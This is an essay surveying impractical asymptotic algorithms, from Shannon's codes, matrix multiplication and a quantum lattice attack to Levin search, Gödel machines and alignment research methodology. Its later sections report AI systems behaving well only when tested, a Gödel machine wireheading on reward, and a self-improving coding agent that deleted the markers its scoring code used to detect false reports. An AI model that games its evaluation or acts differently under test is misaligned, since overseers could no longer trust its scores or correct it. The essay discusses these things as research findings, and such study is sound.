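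Neither success came from refining the unusable procedure. Gallager did not speed up the search through random codes, and Karmarkar's method does not use ellipsoids. It is most similar to "barrier" methods from the 1960s that most practitioners had abandoned. Shannon and Leonid Khachiyan, who proved the ellipsoid bound, had each shown that a good method was possible, and Shannon had also established the exact limit on its performance.

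### Primes and matrices

The 2002 primality test of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena has had no practical successor. The best proven version takes about b⁶ steps for a number of b bits, whereas one round of the Miller–Rabin test takes about b³ with ordinary multiplication. Ignoring constants, a 2,048-bit number would need 7 × 10¹⁹ steps with the former and 3 × 10¹¹ with forty rounds of Miller–Rabin. Later randomised variants take about b⁴ steps, but they are only about as fast as the elliptic-curve method, which specialists use when they need a proof that a number is prime.

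The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and some programmers use his method on large matrices. Theorists spent the next half century lowering the exponent further, but nobody uses the resulting methods. According to the list in Computational Complexity, the record was 2.376 in 1990 and 2.371177 in August 2026, when Google DeepMind set it with an AI-based optimiser. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the improvement since 1990 would save about 4 per cent of the operations if the constant factors were equal.

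OpenAI then used a completely different approach to bring the exponent down to 9/4, or 2.25, in a preprint of 2 October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how human researchers rebuilt that result within weeks and extended it to every number system that allows division. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent, which few had expected. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. In his view, they had no strong argument for that value, even after decades of falling records.

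The lower bound has a stated constant, so we can apply it to matrices of ordinary size. Any algorithm for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. Below n = 625 this is weaker than Markus Bläser's older bound of 2.5n². At n = 10,000 the schoolbook method uses 10¹² multiplications and Strassen's uses about 1.7 × 10¹¹, while the new lower bound is 5 × 10⁸. The theorem therefore leaves room for a practical algorithm that uses several hundred times fewer multiplications than Strassen's, though nobody has found one in 57 years.

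### What separates the cases

Shannon's random codes were already good at a length of 1,000, and their only fault was the time it took to decode them. Gallager could therefore try to keep that performance while looking for a structure that made decoding fast. The record-setting matrix multiplication algorithms offer no comparable performance at usable sizes, because they are faster than Strassen's method only on matrices too large to store.

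A successor also needs room to improve on what people already use. In 1948 engineers had no codes near capacity. Programmers in 2002 already had a primality test that was fast and almost never wrong, so a faster proof of primality would have gained them little. Sometimes the largest possible speedup is known from the start. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem with a deterministic algorithm that finds minimum spanning trees in linear time. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best earlier method took n·α(n) steps, where α is the inverse of the Ackermann function. For any input that could physically exist, α(n) is at most 4, so with equal constants the new algorithm is at most four times as fast.

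Easy tests may have mattered most. Gallager's decoder isn't guaranteed to be optimal on the codes that phones use, because its estimates are exact only when the network of bits and checks has no loops, and those codes have many. Engineers use it anyway because they can count the errors. A linear programming solver can output its answer with a short certificate that no better one exists. In both fields, people could go well beyond what the theorems covered and find out the same day whether their results were worse.

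These conclusions come from a handful of famous cases, which are a biased sample. Nobody keeps a register of impractical theorems, so the following figures are invented to illustrate the bias. Suppose that one impractical theorem in twenty leads to something practical, and that writers mention nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures. Out of 1,000 theorems there would be 50 successes and 950 failures, and readers would hear of 45 successes and 95 failures. Nearly a third of the cases they knew would be successes, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

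*galactic algorithms* (Lipton, 2010) defends such algorithms with examples, and the choice of examples affects the argument. Lipton's best example is Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring integers on a quantum computer, which led to thousands of further papers. But Shor's method is not really galactic. It lacks a machine to run on, and with one it would beat its rivals on the key sizes people use today. Lipton's other example, the graph-minor algorithms, is galactic, but in 2010 he could report only attempts to make them practical.

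The bias also runs in the other direction, because a theorem without a successor may be too recent to have one. Anyone compiling such a record in 1985 would have counted Gallager's codes among the failures. The primality test is now 24 years old, younger than Gallager's codes were when MacKay and Neal revived them.

### The Fourier transform in autumn 2026

Between October and December 2026, AI systems produced so many asymptotic results that specialists had to decide within days how seriously to take each one. Vitalik judged that most, but not all, were galactic, meaning that their advantages appear only on inputs too large to arise in practice.

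The discrete Fourier transform turns N samples of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of its component frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, has done this in about N log N operations since 1965. On 6 October OpenAI released an asymptotically faster algorithm. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new exponent of the logarithm as 0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. For a million samples, log N is about 20, and the lower exponent saves about three parts in ten trillion. Cook (2026) wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the FFT was no longer the fastest method, but only "in some VERY theoretical sense".

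Seven weeks later OpenAI settled the exponent at one half. The result is about linear circuits, in which each gate computes a weighted sum of two values already available. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) gives both the lower and upper bounds. A circuit needs at least a constant times N√(log N) gates, and for every ε > 0, N(log N)^(1/2+ε) gates are enough, up to a constant. Earlier proofs that N log N gates were necessary had assumed restrictions on the circuit, such as allowing no weight larger than 1. The new lower bound allows arbitrary weights.

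Someone who dismissed the October result as too small to matter would have been badly wrong about where the exponent was heading, but right about software. At a million samples √20 is about 4.5, so Maier puts the largest possible saving at a factor of four or five before constants. The circuit model also doesn't count moving data in memory, which takes most of the running time of a real FFT, and it allows weights so large or so delicate that rounding errors could ruin the answer. OpenAI gave no explicit constant for its upper bound. The constant in the lower bound matters too, since a very small one would leave room for a larger saving than Maier's figure.

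Few experts quantify how much such results change their beliefs, but Aaronson did in the post that mentions spanning trees. His confidence in P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, had been 97 per cent. He lowered it to 95 after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96 after Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. In odds, he went from about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1, then up to 24 to 1. The algorithm that refuted the hypothesis thus reduced his odds by two fifths, although it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula a computer could hold. That change is reasonable for a belief about which algorithms exist, but the algorithm gives no reason to expect faster SAT solvers next year.

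### An attack on post-quantum encryption

A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break most of the public-key encryption now in use. To prepare, the US standards institute NIST has standardised replacements based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking these replacements means finding a grid point near a given position, using a description of the grid that makes the point hard to find. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *structured* lattices, which consist of k blocks, each defined by polynomials with n coefficients, where k is called the rank and n the degree. The structure makes keys shorter and computation faster. The best practical attacks ignore it, and designers assumed it gave an attacker no significant help.

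On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time, ignoring smaller factors, as

n^(p(k) log n),

where p is a polynomial. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than any power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Earlier attacks take exponential time.

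The standards, however, keep n at 256 and make keys stronger by raising the rank k, from 2 in ML-KEM-512 to 4 in ML-KEM-1024. The attack's advantage appears as n grows, and raising k makes the attack slower. With n = 256, log n is 8, and the formula becomes 2^(64p(k)). CIRG estimated that attacking the smallest keys would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. If we take the formula literally, p(2) must then be greater than 15.6.

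A rough calculation shows how far the new attack is from threatening ML-KEM-512, which its designers wanted to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key. Suppose that the older attacks take 2^(n/2) steps at rank 2, which gives 2¹²⁸ at n = 256, and that p(2) is 16. The new attack then becomes faster at a degree of about 4,800. A key could reasonably be that large, but either attack would need about 2²⁴⁰⁰ steps to break it. To break a real ML-KEM-512 key in 2¹²⁸ steps, somebody would have to reduce p(2) to 2, and this eightfold cut would be a large improvement because p(2) is in the exponent.

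Nobody who examined the attack disputed that it was useless at these sizes. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own paper explicitly states this, and that the security firm Trail of Bits advised users of the standards to do nothing for now. Three independent researchers who confirmed the attack for KQED's *Anthropic Has Found a Theoretical Way to Crack Advanced Encryption* found it surprising in theory but completely impractical.

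The experts nevertheless became less sure that the standards will hold in the long run. Their trust had rested partly on the belief that no quantum algorithm could make much use of the structure, and one now does. CIRG expects improvements in the near future and says it is an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real keys. Ryan wants researchers to reassess the strength of the keys. Anthropic had also searched for better attacks on unstructured lattices and found none, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those lattices. So the findings changed how the two families of cryptosystem compare, even though they broke neither.

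The advice that followed fits this evidence well. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the US National Security Agency that week in urging a fast move to post-quantum encryption.

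### Recht's complaint and Aaronson's answer

Ben Recht, who works on optimisation and machine learning at Berkeley, thinks that theorists have lost sight of what efficiency was supposed to mean. He says applied mathematicians build a model to solve a practical problem, the model raises new puzzles, and dozens of papers later people are working on those puzzles and have forgotten the original problem. Recht considers complexity theory the clearest example. Theorists there defined a good algorithm as one that runs in polynomial time, and he says this led to "a zoo of confusing complexity results unmoored from the realities of computation". In *Cryptopocalypse*, written a day after Anthropic published its lattice attack, Recht (2026) called the attack a "total nothing result". He wrote that it needs a quantum computer larger than the universe, and that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor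 discovered how to break it.

Aaronson (2026) assessed the attack in *Now It Can Be Told* the day before Recht wrote, so he was not replying to Recht. He agreed that it posed no imminent danger, partly because of the huge constants. But he wrote that constants "can be and very often are improved", and concluded that the structured problems could no longer be regarded as hard for quantum computers. He had met the demand for practical results before. In *Before we start on quantum*, he complains about listeners who respond to a survey of recent progress in quantum hardware by asking for the largest number that anyone has factored with it. He compares them to someone dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a small explosion. The largest number factored can stay the same for years while everything needed to factor a larger one improves.

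Recht and Aaronson agree about what the lattice attack can do today but disagree about how often an improvement in the constants is large enough to matter. The record favours Recht more than Aaronson's "very often" suggests. Constants do fall quickly once people try to reduce them. Theorists more than halved the constant for the AKS sorting network within two years, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month after the first. But the sorting network is still useless, and simplifying a proof does not make a SAT solver faster. In the two clear successes, coding and linear programming, people replaced the unusable procedure with a different one.

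Recht's example of RSA counts against his argument, though. Shor's algorithm has never factored a number of any practical interest, yet governments and companies are replacing RSA because of it. They have good reason to, since a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them when a quantum computer exists, and replacing a cryptosystem everywhere takes many years. If a replacement costs 1 unit and a successful attack would cost 100, replacing is worthwhile as soon as the chance of an attack exceeds 1 per cent. A theorem can easily raise the probability above a threshold that low. But someone who wants to rely on a usable procedure needs the probability to be high, so an unusable result can justify precautions against a technique without justifying reliance on it.

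Aaronson also defends this research on grounds that do not depend on practical successors. In *Do theoretical computer scientists despise practitioners?*, he writes that anyone who wants to understand the ultimate limits of computation should follow the question wherever it leads, even to models that "won't be practical for a million years". That is a fair reason to do the research, but it gives an engineer no reason to expect practical results from it.

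Theorists had a similar argument ten years earlier, when Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, criticised journalists for overselling theoretical results. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow replied that inexact stories were worth accepting for the sake of public interest. He also defended the use of unproved assumptions, such as the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, because nobody was likely to disprove them soon. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the first and proved the second. Experts can evidently be wrong in either direction about what is possible in principle, including about which unusable procedures will never exist.

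### Unbounded analysis in alignment research

Alignment researchers have had the same dispute since the mid-2010s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, held that researchers should first work out how to solve the alignment problem with unlimited computing power, and then look for an efficient method. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case in the essay *Methodology of unbounded analysis*. He separates problems that people could solve with an unlimited computer from problems for which they could not write the program even then. Chess is in the first group. His example of the second is building an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. With unlimited computing power, the agent could predict the effects of every action, but nobody knows how to define "diamond" so that the definition still picks out the right thing when the agent revises its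 theory of physics.

The model for this approach is Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that a famous chess-playing machine must be a hoax, since in chess, unlike arithmetic, no move follows necessarily from the one before. The machine was a hoax, but Poe was wrong about chess. Shannon pointed out that a machine could in principle examine every continuation to the end of the game and choose a move that leads to the best result it can force. He put the number of continuations at about 10¹²⁰, so a computer examining a million a second would take some 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. He then proposed an approximation in which the machine searches a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches by counting pieces and judging features such as mobility. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, still worked broadly this way.

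Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, applied the lesson to alignment in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He argued that people could not build a beneficial AI system by brute force even with enough computing power, so they must be missing something other than efficiency. He also considered it dangerous to create a powerful system without understanding why it works.

MIRI's best argument is that if a method fails even with unlimited computing power, faster chips and larger training runs will not fix it, and it is better to know this early. Garrabrant's example of an approach that never converges is a failure of this kind. An unbounded solution also gives people something definite to approximate. For example, Shannon's paper turned the aspiration to make a machine play chess well into the problem of estimating a quantity.

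Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, assessed MIRI's work in 2016 with help from outside reviewers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other work the foundation might fund. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own judgment. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, influenced by one machine learning researcher's very favourable review of the paper on logical induction.

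Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the foundation, explained his own doubts in a 2017 essay. He thought it unlikely that the first advanced AI systems would be understandable in MIRI's terms. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest precedents for MIRI's work, and neither seemed to have helped anyone build or understand a practical system. He also noticed that few machine learning researchers outside MIRI found the approach promising. Dewey was more hopeful about training systems to reason and act in ways humans would endorse, because that work could use developers' existing methods. He still saw some value in having a few people pursue a different approach.

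The chess example supports the critics more than MIRI's use of it suggests. With unlimited computing power, exhaustive search would solve Go as well as chess, and anyone could have written such a program for either game in 1950. Searching a few moves ahead and counting pieces gives decent play in chess, but this approach failed in Go for half a century because there is no simple way to score an unfinished position. Go programs became strong only when researchers replaced exhaustive lookahead with random sampling and, in 2016, scored positions with a neural network trained on games. The unbounded analysis gave no information about whether a crude approximation would play well in either game.

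Chess also came with a complete definition of winning. Shannon's unlimited program was short because the rules already specified what to maximise. In alignment, specifying what to maximise is the unsolved part, as MIRI itself insisted. The unbounded problem is therefore worth studying, because solving it would be real progress. But Shannon's success is weak evidence that we can solve it, since he started with a known goal.

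Work in other fields supports MIRI's claim that studying unusable procedures can reveal what is possible and what is missing. It gives little reason to expect that a usable alignment method will follow from an unusable one. Where usable methods did follow, researchers could easily test each new attempt, and alignment differs most from those fields in this respect. A coding engineer who replaces the ideal decoder with an approximation can measure the error rate by transmitting known messages, but a developer who approximates an ideal overseer may not find out what was lost, particularly if the system under test can recognise tests and behave well in them.

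Under the debate theorem, a judge with limited time can supervise debaters with unlimited computing power. This resembles Shannon's theorem in one encouraging respect, since the judge's share of the work is already practical and only the debaters' share is not. Researchers could look for a protocol that keeps the judge's accuracy but requires less computation from the debaters, much as Gallager kept the performance of random codes but reduced the computation needed for decoding. They can count the judge's mistakes on questions whose answers they can check independently, but they can't do this for the questions developers want debate for, whose answers no human can check.

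A usable procedure can also take decades to arrive. Deep Blue came 47 years after Shannon's chess paper, and Gallager's codes took about 40 years to reach ordinary products. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it considered alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), keeping the premise that developers grow AI systems without understanding how they work. They proposed an international halt to development, which would give research of every kind more time.

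UK AISI took up a form of the older programme in 2025 when it asked for asymptotic guarantees. Unlike MIRI's programme, UK AISI's treats the limits on the judge's and the debaters' computing power as part of the problem from the start. AI systems may also shorten the wait for a usable procedure. OpenAI's final answer on the Fourier transform came seven weeks after its first gain, but both results were theorems, and MRI scanners still run the FFT.

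## Universal search: what the constant does to claims about optimal problem-solvers

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a single short procedure that solves any problem whose answers are easy to check, and is slower than the best program for that problem by at most a constant factor. For this large class of problems, he had already taken the first step of MIRI's programme, which is to find a solution while ignoring how much computation it needs. People have since used his result, and two later designs based on it, to argue about how hard general AI is to build and whether a self-improving AI would keep its goals.

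### How Levin search works

Suppose we want a factor of a large number m. We can check a proposed factor with one division, but nobody knows the fastest way to find one. Lance Fortnow's *Universal Search* (2003) nevertheless gives a factoring algorithm that is within a constant factor of the best possible. The algorithm is Levin's procedure, which has three steps.

1. Encode all programs as strings of bits in such a way that no program is the beginning of another.
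2. Run all of them in parallel, giving each program p a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the total time. With this kind of encoding, the fractions add up to at most 1.
3. Check everything that any program outputs, and stop at the first correct answer.

Suppose p needs t steps to find and check a factor. After T steps in total, p has run for T/2^(l(p)) steps, so it finishes when T = 2^(l(p)) · t at the latest. The slowdown of 2^(l(p)) does not depend on m, so O-notation omits it. The same argument applies to every program on the list, including the fastest, and nobody has to know which one that is.

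A real computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so it works in rounds. In round i it restarts every program p of at most i bits and runs it for 2^(i−l(p)) steps. A round takes at most 2^i steps, and p has enough time once 2^i reaches 2^(l(p)) · t. All the rounds together take at most four times the number of steps in the first calculation, which has the same effect as making p two bits longer.

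One program on the list prints the right factor. If the factor has n bits, that program is slightly longer than n bits, so Levin search is never much worse than trying every possible answer.

### What a real budget buys

Levin search finds a program p that solves the problem in t steps if l(p) + log₂ t is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations available, where l(p) is the program's length in bits. A large training run uses about 10²⁶, or 2⁸⁶, operations. If the solution runs for 2³⁰ steps, which takes one processor about a second, this leaves 56 bits for the program, enough for seven characters of text.

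The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the whole universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. With that many operations, the search would reach programs of about 369 bits, or 46 bytes. If its reference machine ran Python, that would be roughly enough to reach factoring by trial division, since a two-line Python program that prints the divisors of a number has about 40 characters.

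The slowdown depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. Someone who already had a good factoring program could design a language in which that program was a one-bit instruction, and Levin search would then find it with a slowdown of 2. Jürgen Schmidhuber and others successfully applied Levin search to some machine learning problems in the 1990s, including a search for neural networks with short descriptions.

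### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search needs a quick way to check answers, and its constant multiplies the running time. Marcus Hutter's algorithm, presented in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), avoids both limitations by searching for proofs. It starts from a formal specification of the problem, such as a correct but slow program p*, and runs three processes in parallel.

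- Process A gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all formal proofs. Whenever one shows that some program p always gives the same output as p* and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x, A adds p and its time bound to a list.
- Process B also gets 10 per cent. It works out the listed time bounds for the current input, sharing its time among them much as Levin search does, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound.
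- Process C gets the other 80 per cent. It runs the most promising program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time with whichever program has the lowest bound by then.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p.

The 5 comes from process C. A run may stop just before the answer appears, and C then has to start another that is twice as long. Together its runs take at most 4t_p(x) steps, and dividing by 80 per cent gives 5t_p(x). Hutter works out the other constants as well:

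d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)) and c_p = 40 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²),

where l(t_p) is the length of a program for the time bound and L is the length of the proof in bits. There are about 2^(L+1) candidate proofs of up to that length, and checking each takes on the order of L² steps.

Suppose the proof is one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, which would be remarkably short for a formal proof about a program. If the constant hidden in O(L²) is 1, c_p is about 10²⁴¹⁸. With 10²⁶ operations, the search can cover proofs of up to 67 bits. The last line of the proof has to contain the whole program and its time bound, so 67 bits is too short for any program of interest. Process A does not depend on the input and can save its progress, so a user with many inputs would need to perform the c_p operations only once, but even that is impossible.

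Hutter himself calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and describes the paper as another warning about O-notation. Fortnow points out that the algorithm also ignores any method that works well but has no proof of correctness or speed, whereas Levin search would find it.

### Why the exponential stays

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, shows that a universal search whose slowdown grew only polynomially with program length would imply P = NP. For any satisfiable formula, there is a program that contains a satisfying assignment and outputs it when given that formula. The program's length and running time are both proportional to the size of the formula. A universal search with a polynomial slowdown would therefore find a satisfying assignment in polynomial time whenever one exists, which would solve SAT.

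The same argument applies to Hutter's additive term, c_p. Hutter speculated that "holographic" proofs, which a computer can check exponentially faster than ordinary ones, might reduce his constants to their logarithms. The logarithm of c_p is roughly the length of the proof, and Trevisan notes that an additive term polynomial in the lengths of the program and its proof would also imply P = NP. Faster checking cannot in general reduce c_p to its logarithm, because most of c_p comes from the number of candidate proofs.

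Trevisan's theorem rules out only a polynomial slowdown. A slowdown of 2^(l(p)/100) would be consistent with the theorem and would let the search reach programs of 5,600 bits on a training budget, up from 56, but nobody has a universal search with that slowdown.

Program length causes the same trouble in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and Levin constructed a function that is guaranteed to be one-way if any one-way function exists. According to Trevisan, if no one-way function has a program shorter than 200 bits, the guarantee does not apply to inputs shorter than about 2⁴⁵⁰ bits.

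In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that his supervisor, Andrei Kolmogorov, found this kind of optimality too abstract for the question at hand. Kolmogorov was much more interested in a side remark, that every search problem can be translated into a single problem about tiling, and thought Levin should publish that instead. Levin published the remark and, with Kolmogorov's agreement, included the optimal search in the same paper. The remark became part of the theory of NP-completeness.

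Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He asks whether a complete search problem, one to which all the others reduce, has an algorithm so fast that no other algorithm is ten times faster on any infinite subset of inputs. Such an algorithm, he says, would need a reference machine that wastes almost no bits in describing a solution, because each wasted bit doubles the search time.

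Human success in mathematics is weak evidence about how well universal search would work from a blank start. Mathematicians begin with an evolved brain, years of training and a library of earlier proofs, which make some guesses far more likely than others.

### Guiding the search with a learned model

The derivation of Levin search does not require program p's share of time to be 2^(−l(p)). If p needs t steps and gets a share q, it finishes within t/q steps of the search, a slowdown of 1/q. *Frontier Search*, by Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, describes a search that works with any such shares, and with other trade-offs between length and speed. A model that has learned what solutions tend to look like can therefore replace program length in setting the shares. According to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), a model that compresses the description of a solution by Δ bits makes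 the search find it 2^Δ times faster. Language models can supply the probabilities. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), for example, prompts one with inputs and outputs and uses its distribution over source code as the prior over programs.

The idea also works for problems that take a sequence of moves to solve. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lelis and colleagues, 2018) assumes a policy, a model that gives a probability to each possible next move. Its Levin tree search examines sequences in increasing order of d/π, where d is the length of the sequence and π is the probability the policy gives it. The paper proves that the number of positions the search examines before finding a solution is at most that solution's d/π.

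For the proof, let c be the solution's d/π. When the search reaches the solution, everything it has examined has a d/π of at most c, so each branch has a length of at most c times its probability. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most c. The search has to consider length as well as probability, because otherwise it could get stuck on an endless branch.

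Suppose a puzzle takes 50 moves to solve and offers four choices at each. The bound is about 6 × 10³¹ positions if the policy gives all four choices equal probability, but about 9,700 if it always gives the right move a probability of 0.9. With a policy that gives every choice equal probability, the bound is close to what the search needs, as *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) shows for a binary tree. Orseau and colleagues trained a neural network to guide the search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the search did about as well as a leading conventional planner. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the method to reasoning steps, using a language model.

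These bounds are small enough to be useful, but they depend on the probability that the model gives to a correct solution, which no theorem determines. Take a program of 2,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the whole program has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a search needs about 500 million attempts. The search needs only about seven attempts at 0.999 per token, but about 3 × 10⁹¹ at 0.9. The constant therefore depends on the model and the problem, and a model may give a high probability to solutions that resemble its training data and a tiny one to a new kind of solution.

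An engineer could keep the original theorem by spending 1 per cent of the time on plain Levin search. The combined procedure would be asymptotically optimal whatever the model had learned, but with any realistic amount of computing time, that 1 per cent would find no program longer than about six bytes. Every useful result would come from the model, and the theorem would not help anyone predict how well the model performed.

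### Computing power and general AI

General AI needs further ideas, not just more computing power to run Levin search. The algorithm fits on a page and is optimal up to a constant, but each doubling of computing power adds just one bit to the length of the programs it can reach. If the power available doubled every year, a search that started at 56 bits would take 944 years to reach programs of 1,000 bits. It would then need about 10³¹⁰ operations, far more than Lloyd's estimate for the universe.

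A weaker version of the claim is true. If a problem has checkable answers and some program can solve it, a search can find the solution without anyone understanding the problem. Developers have also made AI systems far more capable by training them with more computing power. Training uses that power to learn from data which answers are likely. This raises q, an effect that Levin's theorem doesn't cover. The evidence that scaling works is the measured performance of trained systems, and universal search gives no additional reason to expect that scaling will keep working.

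Much of what people want from general AI also falls outside the theorem. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, observes that an agent cannot use universal search to choose how to behave over its lifetime. Measuring the lifetime reward from one way of behaving would take the agent's whole life, so it could test only one. The time-bounded version of AIXI replaces such tests with proofs, but when it considers programs of up to l bits and t steps, it takes about t · 2^l steps to choose each action.

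### The Gödel machine

To get around these constants, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. The initial software contains an ordinary method for acting in the world, a set of axioms, and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the software, and a utility function u, which measures the machine's expected performance.

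The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now leads to a higher u than carrying on unchanged. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite. Carrying on unchanged includes searching for better rewrites, so the proof must show that this rewrite is worth more than waiting. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The machine can also replace u, but only after proving that the new function is better according to the old one.

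This looks like what alignment researchers want from a self-improving system. If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a rewrite that lowers its expected utility. This part of the guarantee is unusually strong. It applies from the first step, so the finite-prefix argument does not weaken it.

The constant makes the Gödel machine useless rather than unsafe. Schmidhuber's theorem applies to the rewrites the machine makes but doesn't guarantee that it will make any. A machine that never finds a proof runs its original software forever without violating the theorem. The initial searcher is a form of universal search, which takes time proportional to 1/P(w) to find a proof-generating program w with prior probability P(w). If w is 20 instructions long and the language has 64 equally likely instructions, 1/P(w) is 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶.

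Schmidhuber replies that Levin's and Hutter's methods cannot escape slowdowns typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, whereas a Gödel machine can remove them by rewriting its own searcher. But the machine must first prove that the new searcher is better, and it has to find that proof with the old searcher. Schmidhuber points out that some useful rewrites may have short proofs, for example a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes. Whether the machine ever makes its first rewrite depends on whether its designers choose axioms and a language that make such proofs easy to find.

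The machine cannot make some rewrites, however fast it is, because no consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic can prove every truth about arithmetic. Replacing the proof searcher raises a difficulty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 as the "Löbian obstacle". The natural reason to trust a successor that acts only on proofs is that whatever the axioms prove is true, but a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that about its own axioms. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with the related observation that the factor-5 algorithm cannot be proved correct in the proof system it searches, because such a proof would establish the system's own consistency.

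The guarantee also protects whatever goal the designers wrote down. Schmidhuber's usual choice for u is the expected total of a reward signal. He notes that if endlessly repeating one "pleasure center-activating action" earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. With a known lifetime of 100 years, it might spend ten of them building faster hardware from the resources around it. Both decisions follow u, but neither is likely to be what the designers intended. Given true axioms, a Gödel machine provably keeps its goal, but no one can run a useful one, and the proof doesn't show whether the goal was good.

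### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does improve itself, by dropping the requirement to prove that each change helps. It starts with a simple coding agent made up of a fixed language model and Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads logs of its test results, proposes a change and edits its own code. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

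After 80 rounds using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks from open-source projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Two simpler versions of the system did worse: one in which the original agent made all the changes, and one that kept only the latest agent. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent scored 19.0 per cent and the best one 59.5.

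Other self-improving agents have since scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one that reached 78.3 per cent on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, but it used a newer language model, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine could have made a change that lowered its score only with a proof that the change would lead to better performance later. Zhang and colleagues could keep the weaker versions without such a proof. This freedom is a large part of why their system works, but it also removes the Gödel machine's guarantee. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran every agent in a sandbox with time limits and did not let the system change the rules for managing the archive.

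A side experiment showed why the warning matters. The team asked the system to reduce an agent's false reports of having used a tool. Sakana AI, which took part in the work, reported that in some runs the system earned a high score without solving the problem, by deleting the markers that the scoring code used to detect the false reports.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable test can accept exactly the changes that are real improvements. If such a test existed, someone could write a new version of the agent that runs the test on itself and does badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. Adding randomness to the test does not help.

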